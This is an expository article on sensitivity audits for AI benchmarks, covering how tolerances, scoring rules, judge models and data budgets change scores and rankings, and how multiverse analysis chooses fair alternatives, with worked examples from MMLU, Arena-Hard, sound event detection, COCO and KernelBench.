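# Sensitivity Audits in Benchmark Reporting: Testing Results Across Tolerances, Policies and Data Budgets

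## What a sensitivity audit is and why benchmark papers report one

A benchmark is a shared test for AI systems, made up of a set of tasks and a rule for turning a system's answers into a score. Researchers use these scores to compare systems, developers quote them when they release a model, and governments rely on them too. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) cites the UK AI Safety Institute's testing framework and the EU's AI Act as examples of government use.

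A benchmark score depends on both the system and the evaluator's choices. The evaluator chooses how far an answer may differ from the reference answer and still count as correct (the tolerance); the rules for running and scoring the test, such as what to do when the system runs out of time (the policies); and how much data to allow for training or testing (the data budget). Often several choices would be equally defensible. A sensitivity audit is a planned re-evaluation under several reasonable settings, with a report of which conclusions change.

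### How one system earns several correct scores

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and the scoring rule is the metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the parts with GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. The ability being tested is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only to answers that match the reference answer. The harness is the software that presents items to a model, runs it and collects its answers for scoring.

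An evaluation parameter is anything the evaluator must choose before computing a score, such as the prompt wording, the time limit or the error margin. A setting is one complete choice of values for all the parameters, and the reference setting is the one used for the headline score.

Even a multiple-choice test can be scored in more than one way. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) describes three common ways to determine which answer a language model chose. In symbol scoring, the prompt lists the question and all the options, and the harness checks which letter (A, B, C or D) the model rates as the most probable continuation. Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the length-adjusted probabilities of the full answer texts. In cloze scoring, the harness adds each option to the question separately, without listing the others, and picks the one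 with the highest length-adjusted probability. Researchers had used all three in published work, and none is a mistake, but they can give the same model different scores on the same questions.

As an invented example, suppose systems A and B each answer 200 questions that call for a numerical estimate. System A comes within 1% of the true value on 120 questions and within 5% on another 20, and it runs out of time on 10. System B comes within 1% on 126 and within 5% on another 8, and it never runs out of time.

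| Tolerance | Items that time out | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | count as wrong | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| 1% | left out | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| 5% | count as wrong | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| 5% | left out | 73.7% | 67.0% |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

Nobody reran either system to fill in this table; only the scoring changed. System A's span, its highest score minus its lowest, is 13.7 points, against 4 points for System B. The order of the two also changes, which makes them a rank reversal. A paper that printed only the top row would tell its readers that B is better, and every figure in that paper would be accurate. (The 0.2-point lead in the second row is worth less than half an item and should impress nobody.)

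### Sensitivity, chance and validity

People often confuse three concerns about a score. Sensitivity is how much the score changes when the evaluator changes a choice. Chance variation is how much it changes when the evaluator repeats the evaluation with the same choices. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) separates sensitivity from chance unusually cleanly in an experiment on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model judges which of two other models gave the better answer. Yorke kept 500 prompts and both models' answers fixed, so that only the judging could vary. The judge ran at temperature zero, which should make its output repeatable but doesn't quite do so on commercial servers. Three runs with identical instructions gave the candidate model 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 points out of 100, a spread of about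 a point due to chance. Yorke then told the judge to return only a verdict, without reasoning first, which also meant dropping several other instructions. The score fell by 4.09 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.47 to 5.68. This drop counts as sensitivity because it is larger than the variation between reruns.

Another set of instructions, which put factual accuracy ahead of helpfulness, lowered the overall score by only 0.49 points, well inside the range of the reruns. But it changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 26.9% of prompts, while simply repeating a setup changed about 20%. The overall score barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two unchanged runs, for example, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in the candidate's favour and 49 against it. The choice of criteria therefore matters little to someone comparing two models on average, but the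 individual verdicts are too sensitive to it for someone who uses them one by one, for example as training labels, to treat the two sets as interchangeable.

Rerunning a benchmark cannot settle whether its scores are valid. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. Their example is a benchmark that reuses problems from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The numbers in these problems are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. A model could earn the same AIME score under every prompt format and scoring rule, and the score would still be poor evidence about arithmetic in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes the general point that reliability is necessary but not sufficient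 for validity.

A sensitivity audit can raise doubts about a benchmark's validity, but it cannot rule them out. If a score drops sharply when the evaluator requires a different output format, the benchmark is probably measuring skill with formats along with whatever else it measures. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require output in a structured format.

### Where the idea comes from

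Scientists and engineers who build mathematical models have long used sensitivity analysis to work out how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, insist that a proper analysis varies all the doubtful assumptions together before identifying which ones drive the result. They compare the model to a scaffold of joined stairs, whose stability is poorly tested by shaking one stair at a time. The same applies to benchmarks, where changing the prompt may affect results only under a particular scoring rule.

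The main purpose of that paper, however, was to propose a broader practice called "sensitivity auditing". Saltelli and colleagues meant it for models that governments use to justify decisions. Their seven rules include watching for mathematics that serves to impress, looking for unstated assumptions, and checking that the model addresses the right problem. In one of their cases, the Dutch institute for public health estimated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Its ministry had asked it to assume that the link was causal. A later review found 35 assumptions behind the figure. Those with the most influence on the answer had the weakest support, and the most troublesome ones were in risk estimates that the institute had taken from other researchers, so varying the numbers within its own model would not have tested them.

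A sensitivity audit of a benchmark is a different and much narrower practice than Saltelli's, despite the shared name. Saltelli's auditors question who framed the problem, bring in citizens and interested parties as reviewers, and deal with uncertainties that can't be quantified. The benchmark auditor usually accepts the benchmark's purpose, changes some evaluation parameters and records the effect on scores, which is closer to plain sensitivity analysis.

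A more similar method, multiverse analysis, comes from psychology. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) notes that researchers rarely analyse raw data. They first exclude some participants, sort others into groups and combine variables, and at each step several options are reasonable. A multiverse analysis runs the analysis under every reasonable combination of these options and reports all the results.

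Steegen and colleagues used a published study of 275 women for their demonstration. The study had found that fertility affects religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Its analysis required decisions about which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, whom to exclude, and whether a woman who was "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. Steegen and colleagues collected alternatives, mostly from other papers by the same research group. Varying five choices gave 180 combinations, of which 120 had no internal contradictions. The original analysis had a p-value of 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only 7 of the 120 combinations fell below that threshold. About 6 would be expected to do so if there were no effect, though the comparison is rough because all the analyses share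 the same women.

The results were less clear in a second study of 502 women, where 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result. They depended heavily on the definition of "single". Most of the analyses that placed the ambiguous group among the women in relationships found nothing significant. A major purpose of the method is to reveal this kind of detail, which researchers can use to decide which measurement to improve. Steegen and colleagues did not offer a threshold for robustness, and they conceded that listing the reasonable options takes judgement. They also argued that preregistration, or committing to an analysis before seeing the data, is no substitute. It stops researchers from picking the option that best supports their hypothesis, but readers still see the result of only one option.

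The method has since spread well beyond psychology. *MultiCurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026) offers a guide for several disciplines, and *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) brought the method to machine learning. One of the case studies in the 2022 paper examined a dispute over optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's internal weights during training. Earlier work had found that an older procedure, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, beat the popular Adam. Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier with each procedure while varying two parameters: the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and a small constant in Adam's formula that most people leave unchanged. Because both parameters vary continuously, the researchers evaluated 96 combinations and used a statistical model to estimate the rest.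 The older procedure won across a broad middle band of learning rates, but Adam won below about 0.001 and, less certainly, at the very top of the range, so the original claim held for many settings but not in general. The learning rate accounted for nearly all of the variation and the constant for almost none, although two earlier replications had credited the constant with closing the gap.

### Why benchmark papers took it up

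Machine-learning researchers borrowed the idea because adjacent systems on a leaderboard often differ by less than a change of setting can shift their scores. In Yorke's experiment, several of the 28 models scored within about two points of one another, and switching to bare verdicts made a difference of four points. Chance alone also changed the order, with the same model placing 11th, 7th and 11th in the three identical runs.

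Alzahrani and colleagues had made this case two years earlier, when they tested 11 openly available models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, under more than 22 settings. They shuffled the answer options, replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, always put the correct answer in the same position, and switched between the scoring methods described above. Some changes moved models by up to eight places, but others barely affected the ranking. Yi-6b dropped from third to seventh or eighth under some of the changes, while others of similar size, such as Mistral-7b, moved by at most two places. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the harness compared probabilities instead of sampling answers, so a rerun should give almost the same score.

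The eight-place figure is a maximum, and not all the settings behind it are realistic. Benchmark designers do use cloze scoring, but nobody would publish a leaderboard with the correct answer at B on every question, which is a way of provoking a bias. The models also date from 2023, so the figure is not an estimate of how unstable leaderboards are today. It did show that a ranking could depend on details that most readers would never think to ask about. Alzahrani and colleagues were worried about money as well as science, because choosing a model is often the most expensive decision in a project and many teams choose from a leaderboard.

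Reuel and colleagues include "input sensitivity is addressed" among their 46 criteria for a good benchmark. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Sclar and colleagues had argued by 2024 that evaluators should report how scores vary across plausible prompt formats, because formatting alone can change accuracy greatly.

*Executable Boundary Contracts for Sound Event Traces* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) uses the phrase "sensitivity audit" in the context of sound event detection, in which a program listens to a recording and marks when each sound starts and stops. No program marks these times exactly, so the evaluator has to decide how large a timing error is acceptable. No single tolerance suits every use. A tool that aligns speech with a transcript needs precise starts and stops, while a device that waits for a spoken command suffers more from false triggers. Alpay and Alakkad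 call a benchmark fragile if its conclusion changes sharply with the tolerance. They therefore scored the same predictions at five tolerances, from 20 to 160 milliseconds, and the same detector ranked first at all five.

They use "sensitivity audit" only for this tolerance sweep, but the rest of their protocol follows the same logic. They break results down by type of acoustic interference and type of timing error, compare two rules for pairing predicted sounds with real ones, and repeat training with less data and with different random seeds. Their stated aim is to let readers see whether a result is stable "across temporal policy and data budget", where temporal policy means the rules for judging timing.

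Other recent papers do similar work under other names. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a rare case of researchers auditing their own work. After ranking eight model variants by how consistently they analysed prompts, the researchers re-examined seven of their own claims and assumptions. Several results depended on choices they had not documented, including whether the tolerance was absolute or relative and how long to wait before declaring a slow model unavailable. They describe a sorted list of models as "the part a reader retains and the part the sample size supports least". An audit can also strengthen a finding. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), a study of the values that language models express, the researchers wrote five versions of each prompt. Scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), but scores on three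 tasks that involved choosing or acting on values varied by 2.5% or less. The results from those three tasks are therefore more reliable, at least with respect to wording.

It is hard to say how common sensitivity audits have become, because nobody seems to have counted the benchmark papers that report one, let alone tracked their share over time. The impression of growth therefore rests on examples like these. The available counts measure related practices. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of 445 benchmark articles from 2018 to 2024 compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which address chance rather than sensitivity. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) comes closest to sensitivity, finding that 44% of 286 papers in that field described different prompt variations and gave results for them. But most of those are not benchmark papers,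 and trying several prompts to pick the best one is not an audit. At least one related practice has been slow to change. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) judged that 48 of 85 articles on language processing used random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, in a risky way, for example by training with a single fixed seed, and it found that the share had not improved over the years.

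## Listing the evaluation choices and deciding which alternatives are fair

An audit begins with a falsifiable conclusion, such as "System A beats System B on this benchmark" or "System A scores above 80%". These two conclusions need different audits. If a looser tolerance adds six points to both systems' scores, it might lift A above 80% but leaves its lead over B unchanged. Bell and colleagues also chose their measurements to suit each question. They recorded the difference in accuracy when comparing two optimisers, and the accuracy itself when testing how training batch size affects performance on new images.

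The conclusion also determines which parameters must be the same for both systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published official guidance on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to score every model by the same criteria and with the same graders. Prompts and run settings need not always match, because an evaluator who wants to measure each model's best performance may need a different prompt for each. In that case, an auditor who used one prompt for both systems would be testing a different claim.

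### Making the inventory

Next, the auditor lists every parameter that could affect the conclusion. *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis*, the US Government Accountability Office's guidance for cost estimators, also begins with a list of assumptions and calls for documenting a range for each one during data collection. Most of the entries below come from the International Network's guidance, with a few added for tolerances and data budgets.

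| Stage | Parameters to list |
|---|---|
| Test items | Which items, how many, and which to leave out |
| Prompt | Wording, format, worked examples, general instructions |
| Running the model | Randomness of sampling, reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), limits on time and output, number of attempts, safeguards on or off |
| Serving the model | Provider, numerical precision, how much text the model can take in at once |
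| Scoring | Tolerance, rule for matching answers, judge model and its grading instructions |
| Combining results | Average over attempts, majority vote, or credit if any attempt succeeds; mean or worst case across items |
| Training, if the evaluator does any | Amount of data, number of passes through it, learning rate |

The provider is easy to overlook. According to the International Network, companies that serve the same model can offer it with materially different capabilities.

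Software defaults are harder to spot because nobody chose them. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran three published social-science studies under many alternative choices and found defaults or other unstated choices in all three. One study, which fitted statistical models to friendships in school classrooms, did not report the rule for stopping the fitting procedure, so Linde and colleagues had to infer it from the software version. A benchmark auditor can save others that trouble by having the harness print its entire configuration, including default values, and checking it line by line.

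The auditor then marks the parameters that have more than one reasonable value. Short and colleagues, in their guide to multiverse analysis, suggest asking whether a researcher could defend the choice to reviewers if it were the only one in the study. Alternatives can come from a review of published papers, a panel of experts, or many teams submitting their preferred methods. The same question applies to combinations of choices. A tight output limit suits a model that answers directly, and high reasoning effort suits a generous limit, but high effort under a tight limit may cut the model off before it answers. Short and colleagues recommend recording which combinations are excluded and why.

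### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain alternatives

Two values can both be reasonable and still not belong in the same range of results. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, complained that psychologists were calling choices arbitrary without explaining why, and proposed three categories. In a Type E decision, there is good reason to expect the alternatives to give practically the same answer, so the choice is arbitrary. In a Type N decision, the alternatives are not equivalent and at least one is better justified than another. A Type U decision is uncertain, either because there is no strong reason to expect the alternatives to be equivalent or to differ, or because the researcher suspects a difference but cannot tell which alternative is better.

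Alternatives can differ in how well they measure something. If the reference answer is "Nile", a rule that requires identical text will reject "the Nile", so it measures knowledge of rivers less well than a rule that ignores articles. Two reasonable alternatives can also measure different things, such as a model's average accuracy over five attempts and its chance of succeeding at least once in five. Finally, alternatives can differ in precision. For example, a 5,000-item test gives a more precise estimate than a 50-item one. Del Giudice and Gangestad call these differences measurement, effect and power/precision non-equivalence, and they don't claim the list is complete.

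One reason to keep Type N alternatives out of a pooled range is that most combinations would include an inferior option. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 combinations. If one option is better in every case, only one combination in 32, or 3%, uses the better option throughout. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. A median over all the combinations would therefore mostly describe analyses that should not have been run because they use at least one inferior option.

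Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people, setting the direct effect of inflammation on depression at 0.20 on a standardised scale. They first combined every option they could think of: 19 ways to measure inflammation from four biological markers (one of them nearly useless), 16 sets of other variables to adjust for, and four rules for extreme values. The 1,216 resulting estimates ran from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01. Most readers would have concluded from them that there was no effect.

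They then classified the decisions and kept 12 of the 1,216 combinations. Two composite measures of inflammation were close enough to count as equivalent, and so were three cut-offs for extreme values. Whether to adjust for fatigue was uncertain, because they could not determine from the data whether depression causes fatigue or fatigue causes depression. They therefore split the combinations into two sets of six. Leaving out the adjustment was correct for the simulated data, and those estimates fell between 0.14 and 0.16, slightly below the true value because the markers were imperfect. With the adjustment, the estimates fell between −0.04 and 0.01. If they had pooled the two sets, the median would have fallen between 0.01 and 0.14, where there were no estimates.

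The simulation's designers built it to illustrate the danger, so it doesn't show how often real multiverse analyses go wrong like this. The danger may be greater for benchmark audits because they often report a span, and a single bad setting can determine either end of a span, while it takes many to shift a median.

Uncertain alternatives need more care than equivalent ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend examining them separately and treating the analysis as exploratory. Short and colleagues are a little more permissive and let researchers include them in exploratory analyses. A sensible rule for benchmark audits is to pool uncertain alternatives only when readers can also see the results for each one.

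The one good reason to keep inferior alternatives is to find out why published scores for the same model disagree. The auditor then has to run the settings that people actually used, including the poor ones. Short and colleagues make this exception for studies of why findings fail to replicate.

### Applying the categories to machine learning

Linde and colleagues found the categories harder to apply when the choice is between machine-learning models. One study they reran had measured how often German politicians signal "communion" (roughly, warmth towards others) in public statements. The original researchers tried several algorithms on hand-labelled text, picked the language model DeepSeek-V3 because it had the best F1 score (a common measure of classification accuracy), and used it to label 15,000 sentences. They found more communion among politicians from left-leaning parties. Linde and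 colleagues drew up 960 combinations of training data, algorithms, sentence samples and statistical tests.

They classified the choice of statistical test as Type N. The original test used party averages, while their alternative also accounted for differences within parties and so discarded less information. They reported the results separately because the two tests estimate different quantities.

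Linde and colleagues found the choice of algorithm harder to classify. By the usual benchmark standard, the algorithm with the highest F1 score is the best, which would make this a Type N decision and rule out most of the alternatives. They chose Type E for two reasons, though they acknowledged that readers might object. First, an F1 score does not show whether an algorithm's mistakes fall more heavily on some parties than on others, and such a bias could distort the final comparison. Second, other researchers had published similar measurements using the supposedly inferior methods.

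Linde and colleagues' results give readers some grounds to doubt the Type E label for language models, and Type U looks like a better fit. Most estimates pointed in the original direction, but two of the language models gave consistently much lower figures than the other algorithms, and a third model failed to classify more than half of the text. Linde and colleagues themselves concluded that language models "cannot be treated as interchangeable" in applied research. The choice of sample raises a similar doubt. Most estimates from the smallest sample, 2,100 sentences, could not be distinguished from zero, perhaps partly because they were less precise than those from the 15,000-sentence sample.

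For a benchmark auditor, the closest parallel is choosing a judge model. Two judges that both agree closely with human graders on average are not equivalent if one is lenient towards a particular system's style.

### The objection that the grid is a judgement

The grid is the full set of settings the auditor decides to run. Whoever chooses it arguably controls the result, because an auditor who wants a finding to look fragile can add poor alternatives until some of them overturn it. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a dispute over a political-science multiverse that, according to Linde and colleagues, had 3.6 billion combinations. A critic, Auspurg, reanalysed it and found that much of the variation came from models that were no longer justified once she had fixed a clear research question.

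An auditor can also make a finding look solid by testing only alternatives that barely differ. Linde and colleagues imagine someone who calculates the mean of a billion numbers after leaving out one that is close to the mean, then repeats this a million times, leaving out a different number each time. The million results will agree almost perfectly, even though the person never varied any of the choices that matter. An audit with 40 near-identical prompts and a single scoring rule has the same flaw.

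Honest researchers can disagree about the grid too. Rohrer and colleagues, one of whom helped to introduce multiverse analysis in 2016, warn that "every researcher may end up with their own multiverse". They cite two teams that analysed the same three datasets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team found only a small association. The other doubted some of the first team's decisions, chose different analyses and found a substantial negative association for girls who use social media. The results differ partly because the second team asked a narrower question, which is another reason to write down the conclusion first.

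The most direct protection against a rigged grid is to choose its options, and give reasons for them, before seeing the results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators of AI systems register a plan in advance, then document and justify any departure from it. Carro and colleagues point out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to choose flattering metrics, and that registration tends to reduce false positives in other sciences. We still need evidence that it does the same for AI evaluations. Linde and colleagues would go further by having independent experts, with the power to reject options, review the grid before anyone runs it.

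Fixing the grid before seeing results does not guarantee that its settings are well chosen. It is also difficult in practice, because an auditor may need trial runs to discover that a prompt confuses one of the systems. Running those trials on separate items solves this problem. For tuning in general, the International Network suggests using a few items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for adjusting settings and 20–30% for the reported result, and recording every setting tried and discarded. An audit that only checks whether its settings work should need far fewer trial items.

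Taking alternatives from published practice also limits the auditor's freedom, since a critic can check whether other researchers really used them. Steegen and colleagues chose alternatives this way for the fertility study. Rohrer and colleagues consider the approach perfectly sensible for criticising a particular study, but less so for finding the true answer to the research question. Published practice can be narrow, a new benchmark may have none, and a popular method may be worse than a rare one.

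Publishing the full grid of results lets readers remove any option they reject and see what remains. Interactive software for this already exists. Rohrer and colleagues note that this approach requires a lot of work from readers, and removing settings is easier than adding them. Benchmark auditors have an advantage over most psychologists here. If they also release the systems' raw answers, readers can apply a new tolerance or matching rule without rerunning the systems, though a new prompt would still require a new run.

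When the alternatives are statistical models of the results, the auditor can use data instead of opinion to choose between them, by fitting each model to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. The curves that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, fits to its test results could be compared this way. Linde and colleagues describe a related proposal by Riha and co-workers, who start with a large set of models and filter it in rounds by predictive performance, technical diagnostics or fit with theory. But choosing models by their performance complicates any later statistical inference, and the best predictor may still be biased in the respect that matters. The method also can't rank most benchmark parameters, such as a 5% tolerance, because they make no predictions to check.

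Choosing the grid still requires judgement, but together these measures make a bad judgement much harder to hide and give critics something specific to dispute.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 500 factual questions, and a judge model compares each answer with a reference. The paper reports that System A scored 74.2% and System B 71.0%. The conclusion to test is "A answers more questions correctly than B in a single attempt". Before running anything, the auditor lists six parameters. (Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write; 64 of them make about 50 words.)

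| Parameter | Alternatives | Kind | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Four wordings from published papers | Equivalent | Keep all four: each asks for a short answer, and none gives extra help |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Two sets of five | Equivalent | Keep both: the auditor drew them at random from the same pool |
| Output limit | 64 tokens (the harness's default) or 2,048 | Non-equivalent | Fix at 2,048: B writes out its reasoning first, and the default cuts it off |
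| Judge model | Judge 1 (used in the paper) or Judge 2 | Uncertain | Keep both but report them separately: nobody has compared either with human graders |
| Attempts per question | One, or five with credit for any success | Non-equivalent | Drop the five-attempt version: the claim is about a single attempt |
| Random seed | Any three numbers | Equivalent | Drop from the grid: it produces chance variation, which the auditor measures with reruns |

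*Invented example, for illustration only.*

Whether to include the seed is debatable. Linde and colleagues included three seeds among the options in their classroom study, and a seed is arbitrary. But if an audit mixes seeds with prompts, readers can't tell how much of the span is due to chance.

This leaves 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 settings, eight for each judge. Crossing all the alternatives in the table would have produced 192. Suppose that A leads in all eight settings under Judge 1, by 1.8 to 4.2 points, but leads in five and trails in three under Judge 2, with results from 1.4 points ahead to 1.0 behind. A pooled summary, "A leads in 13 of 16 settings", would be true but would hide the effect of the judge. A's lead holds for every combination of prompt and examples under Judge 1, which the paper used, but not under Judge 2. The auditor's next step is to have people grade a sample of the answers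 on which the judges disagree. If one judge is clearly more accurate, the choice becomes non-equivalent and the auditor can drop the other judge.

If the auditor had kept the 64-token limit in the grid, and B had lost so many answers to it that A's lead reached 19 points, the pooled range would stretch from −1 to 19. The upper end would mostly reflect the fact that B reasons before it answers. Whether that is unfair depends on the claim. If the claim is about a product that can display only 50 words, the auditor would be right to fix the limit at 64 tokens and drop the 2,048-token runs.

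## Varying the tolerance for error

Tolerance is usually the easiest parameter to vary because it requires no new runs. Alpay and Alakkad illustrate its effect with a single sound that lasts from 1.00 to 2.00 seconds. A detector marks the sound from 1.06 to 2.40 seconds. This covers 94% of the sound, but the detected start is 60 milliseconds (ms) late and the detected end is 400 ms late. The start counts as correct at a tolerance of 60 ms or more, but the end counts as wrong at any tolerance below 400 ms.

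The scoring also checks length, which may differ from the true length by up to twice the tolerance. This detection is 340 ms too long, so it needs a tolerance of at least 170 ms to pass. Raising the tolerance from 40 to 60 ms lets the start pass, but raising it further to 160 ms changes nothing because the detection still fails on length.

### Six detectors at five tolerances

Alpay and Alakkad ran their sweep on 420 twelve-second recordings, which they made by placing speech, tones and bursts of noise at known times. They then degraded most of the recordings with noise, echo and other distortions. Each score below is the mean of seven checks, covering starts, ends, lengths, missed sounds, false alarms and sounds broken into pieces.

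"Energy" and "Flux" apply thresholds to simple features, such as loudness and changes in the sound's spectrum. "Logistic" is a basic statistical classifier. The other three are neural networks. "Dilated" uses a longer stretch of audio than "CNN", and "Augmented" is the only detector trained on artificially degraded recordings.

| Detector | 20 ms | 40 ms | 80 ms | 120 ms | 160 ms | Span | Average height | Gain from 20 to 160 ms |
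|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.462 | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.560 | 0.572 | 0.110 | 0.540 | 24% |
| Flux | 0.506 | 0.560 | 0.616 | 0.649 | 0.671 | 0.165 | 0.613 | 33% |
| Logistic | 0.421 | 0.470 | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.586 | 0.165 | 0.524 | 39% |
| CNN | 0.458 | 0.487 | 0.515 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.093 | 0.516 | 20% |
| Dilated | 0.497 | 0.522 | 0.541 | 0.551 | 0.562 | 0.065 | 0.540 | 13% |
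| Augmented | 0.724 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.905 | 0.181 | 0.853 | 25% |

*The scores are Alpay and Alakkad's; the last three columns follow from them by arithmetic.*

Augmented ranks first of the six and Flux second at every tolerance. Logistic ranks last at 20 and 40 ms but rises to third at 160 ms. The choice of tolerance therefore affects the claim that Logistic is the worst, but not the claim that Augmented is the best.

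The average height summarises a curve in one number. It is the area under the straight lines joining neighbouring scores, divided by the width of the range, which is 140 ms here. For Energy, the strip from 20 to 40 ms has an area of (0.462 + 0.514) / 2 × 20 = 9.76. The other three strips have areas of 21.14, 22.06 and 22.64, so the total is 75.60 and the average height is 75.60 / 140 = 0.540.

Energy and Dilated have the same average height to three decimal places, but different spans. A user who doesn't yet know what precision an application will need might prefer Dilated, since its score depends less on the answer. But neither figure shows that the two curves cross. Dilated leads by 0.035 at 20 ms and trails by 0.010 at 160 ms, so a user who needs precise timing should choose Dilated, and one who doesn't has a slight reason to choose Energy. (Whether gaps this small exceed chance is a separate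 question.)

The average height also depends on how the evaluator weights the range of tolerances. A plain mean of the five scores gives the strict end more weight, because two of the five tolerances are at 40 ms or below. This mean puts Dilated ahead, 0.535 to 0.530.

Span can mislead on its own too. Augmented's lowest score, 0.724, is higher than any other detector's best, but its span is the largest of the six, which makes it look the least dependable.

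### Why scores rise with tolerance

All six detectors improved each time the tolerance was loosened. This is expected, because a start within 40 ms of the true one is also within 80 ms, so a looser tolerance can't turn a pass into a failure on a check like this. The useful results are the ranking of the systems and how much each one gains relative to the others.

The gains reflect the size of a system's errors. If 60% of starts pass at 40 ms and 75% pass at 80 ms, then 15% of starts are off by between 40 and 80 ms. Alpay and Alakkad's scores combine several checks, so they don't show the share of errors of each size as directly, but Logistic's 39% gain suggests many of its errors are moderate misplacements. Dilated gains only 13%, which suggests most of its failures are too large to pass at any tolerance in the range. A small gain is not always a bad sign, because a system that already scores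 close to 1 has little room to improve.

The rule that a looser tolerance gives a higher score can fail when the scorer has to match detections to sounds. Alpay and Alakkad's scorer considers a pair only if the detection and the sound overlap and at least one end of the detection is within three times the tolerance of the corresponding end of the sound. It then accepts pairs from best fit to worst, using each sound and each detection at most once. Loosening the tolerance admits new pairs, and a new pair can take a detection that would otherwise have been matched to another sound.

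Suppose, for example, that the real sounds last from 0 to 2.0 seconds and from 2.2 to 2.5 seconds, and the detector reports one sound from 0 to 0.1 and another from 0.2 to 2.5. At a tolerance of 40 ms, the long detection is too far off at both ends to pair with the long sound, so the scorer pairs it with the short sound, which ends at the same moment, and pairs the brief detection with the long sound. At 80 ms, the long detection and the long sound become the best-fitting pair, and the short sound has no partner. One of the seven checks passes a sound only if it has a partner and no more than one detection covers it. The short sound passes at 40 ms and fails at 80 ms, while the long sound fails at both, so the score on this check falls from 50% to zero.

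Such collisions seem to be rare in practice. When Alpay and Alakkad switched to a matching method that finds the largest possible number of pairs, none of the six detectors' scores changed.

### Overlap thresholds in object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image, and the scorer compares each box with one drawn by a person. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, so a higher IoU threshold means a stricter tolerance.

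PASCAL VOC, an early benchmark, required an IoU of 0.5. Its successor, COCO, averages the score over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), a survey, links this change to growing attention to how accurately detectors place their boxes.

The detector in *Inside-Outside Net* (2015) used a final step that merged neighbouring boxes by a kind of vote. This step raised the detector's score at a threshold of 0.5 but lowered its COCO average, because merging finds an object's general location while blurring its edges. The version entered in the COCO competition merged only boxes that overlapped much more closely.

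An evaluator who averages over thresholds doesn't have to defend a single one, but is still choosing how to weight them. Half of COCO's thresholds are at 0.75 or above. *TIDE* (2020), a study of detection errors, found that the average is heavily biased towards errors in box placement. For one detector, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the points recoverable by fixing badly placed boxes from 6.2 to 10.6. The paper also describes a method that made no significant difference at 0.5 but greatly improved the average. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that the method finds more objects, when it mainly outlines them better. Publishing the score at each threshold prevents this mistake.

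### Numerical answers and AI-written GPU code

For numerical answers, the evaluator can set an absolute margin, such as 0.01, or a relative one, such as 5%. A relative margin scales with the answer, but it doesn't suit every quantity. If the right answer is the year 1969, a 5% margin accepts anything from 1871 to 2067. If the right answer is 2°C, an answer of 3°C is 50% too high, but after conversion to kelvins the same error is only 0.4%. An auditor should therefore group questions by the kind of quantity before varying the margin.

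Many scorers combine the two margins and accept an output if

|output − reference| ≤ *a* + *r* × |reference|,

where *a* is the absolute tolerance and *r* the relative one. Benchmarks of AI-written GPU code use this formula, and researchers have examined their tolerances unusually closely. *KernelBench* (2025) asks language models to write kernels, which are programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs), to replace operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The scorer runs each kernel and the original on five random inputs and compares every number they produce. It needs some tolerance because computers round as they calculate, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals.

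A common choice is 0.01 for both *a* and *r*, which is far too loose for some tasks. One KernelBench task applies softmax to lists of 393,216 numbers, turning each list into shares that add up to 1. The average share is about 0.0000025, so the absolute tolerance is about 4,000 times as large. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that a kernel returning only zeros would pass.

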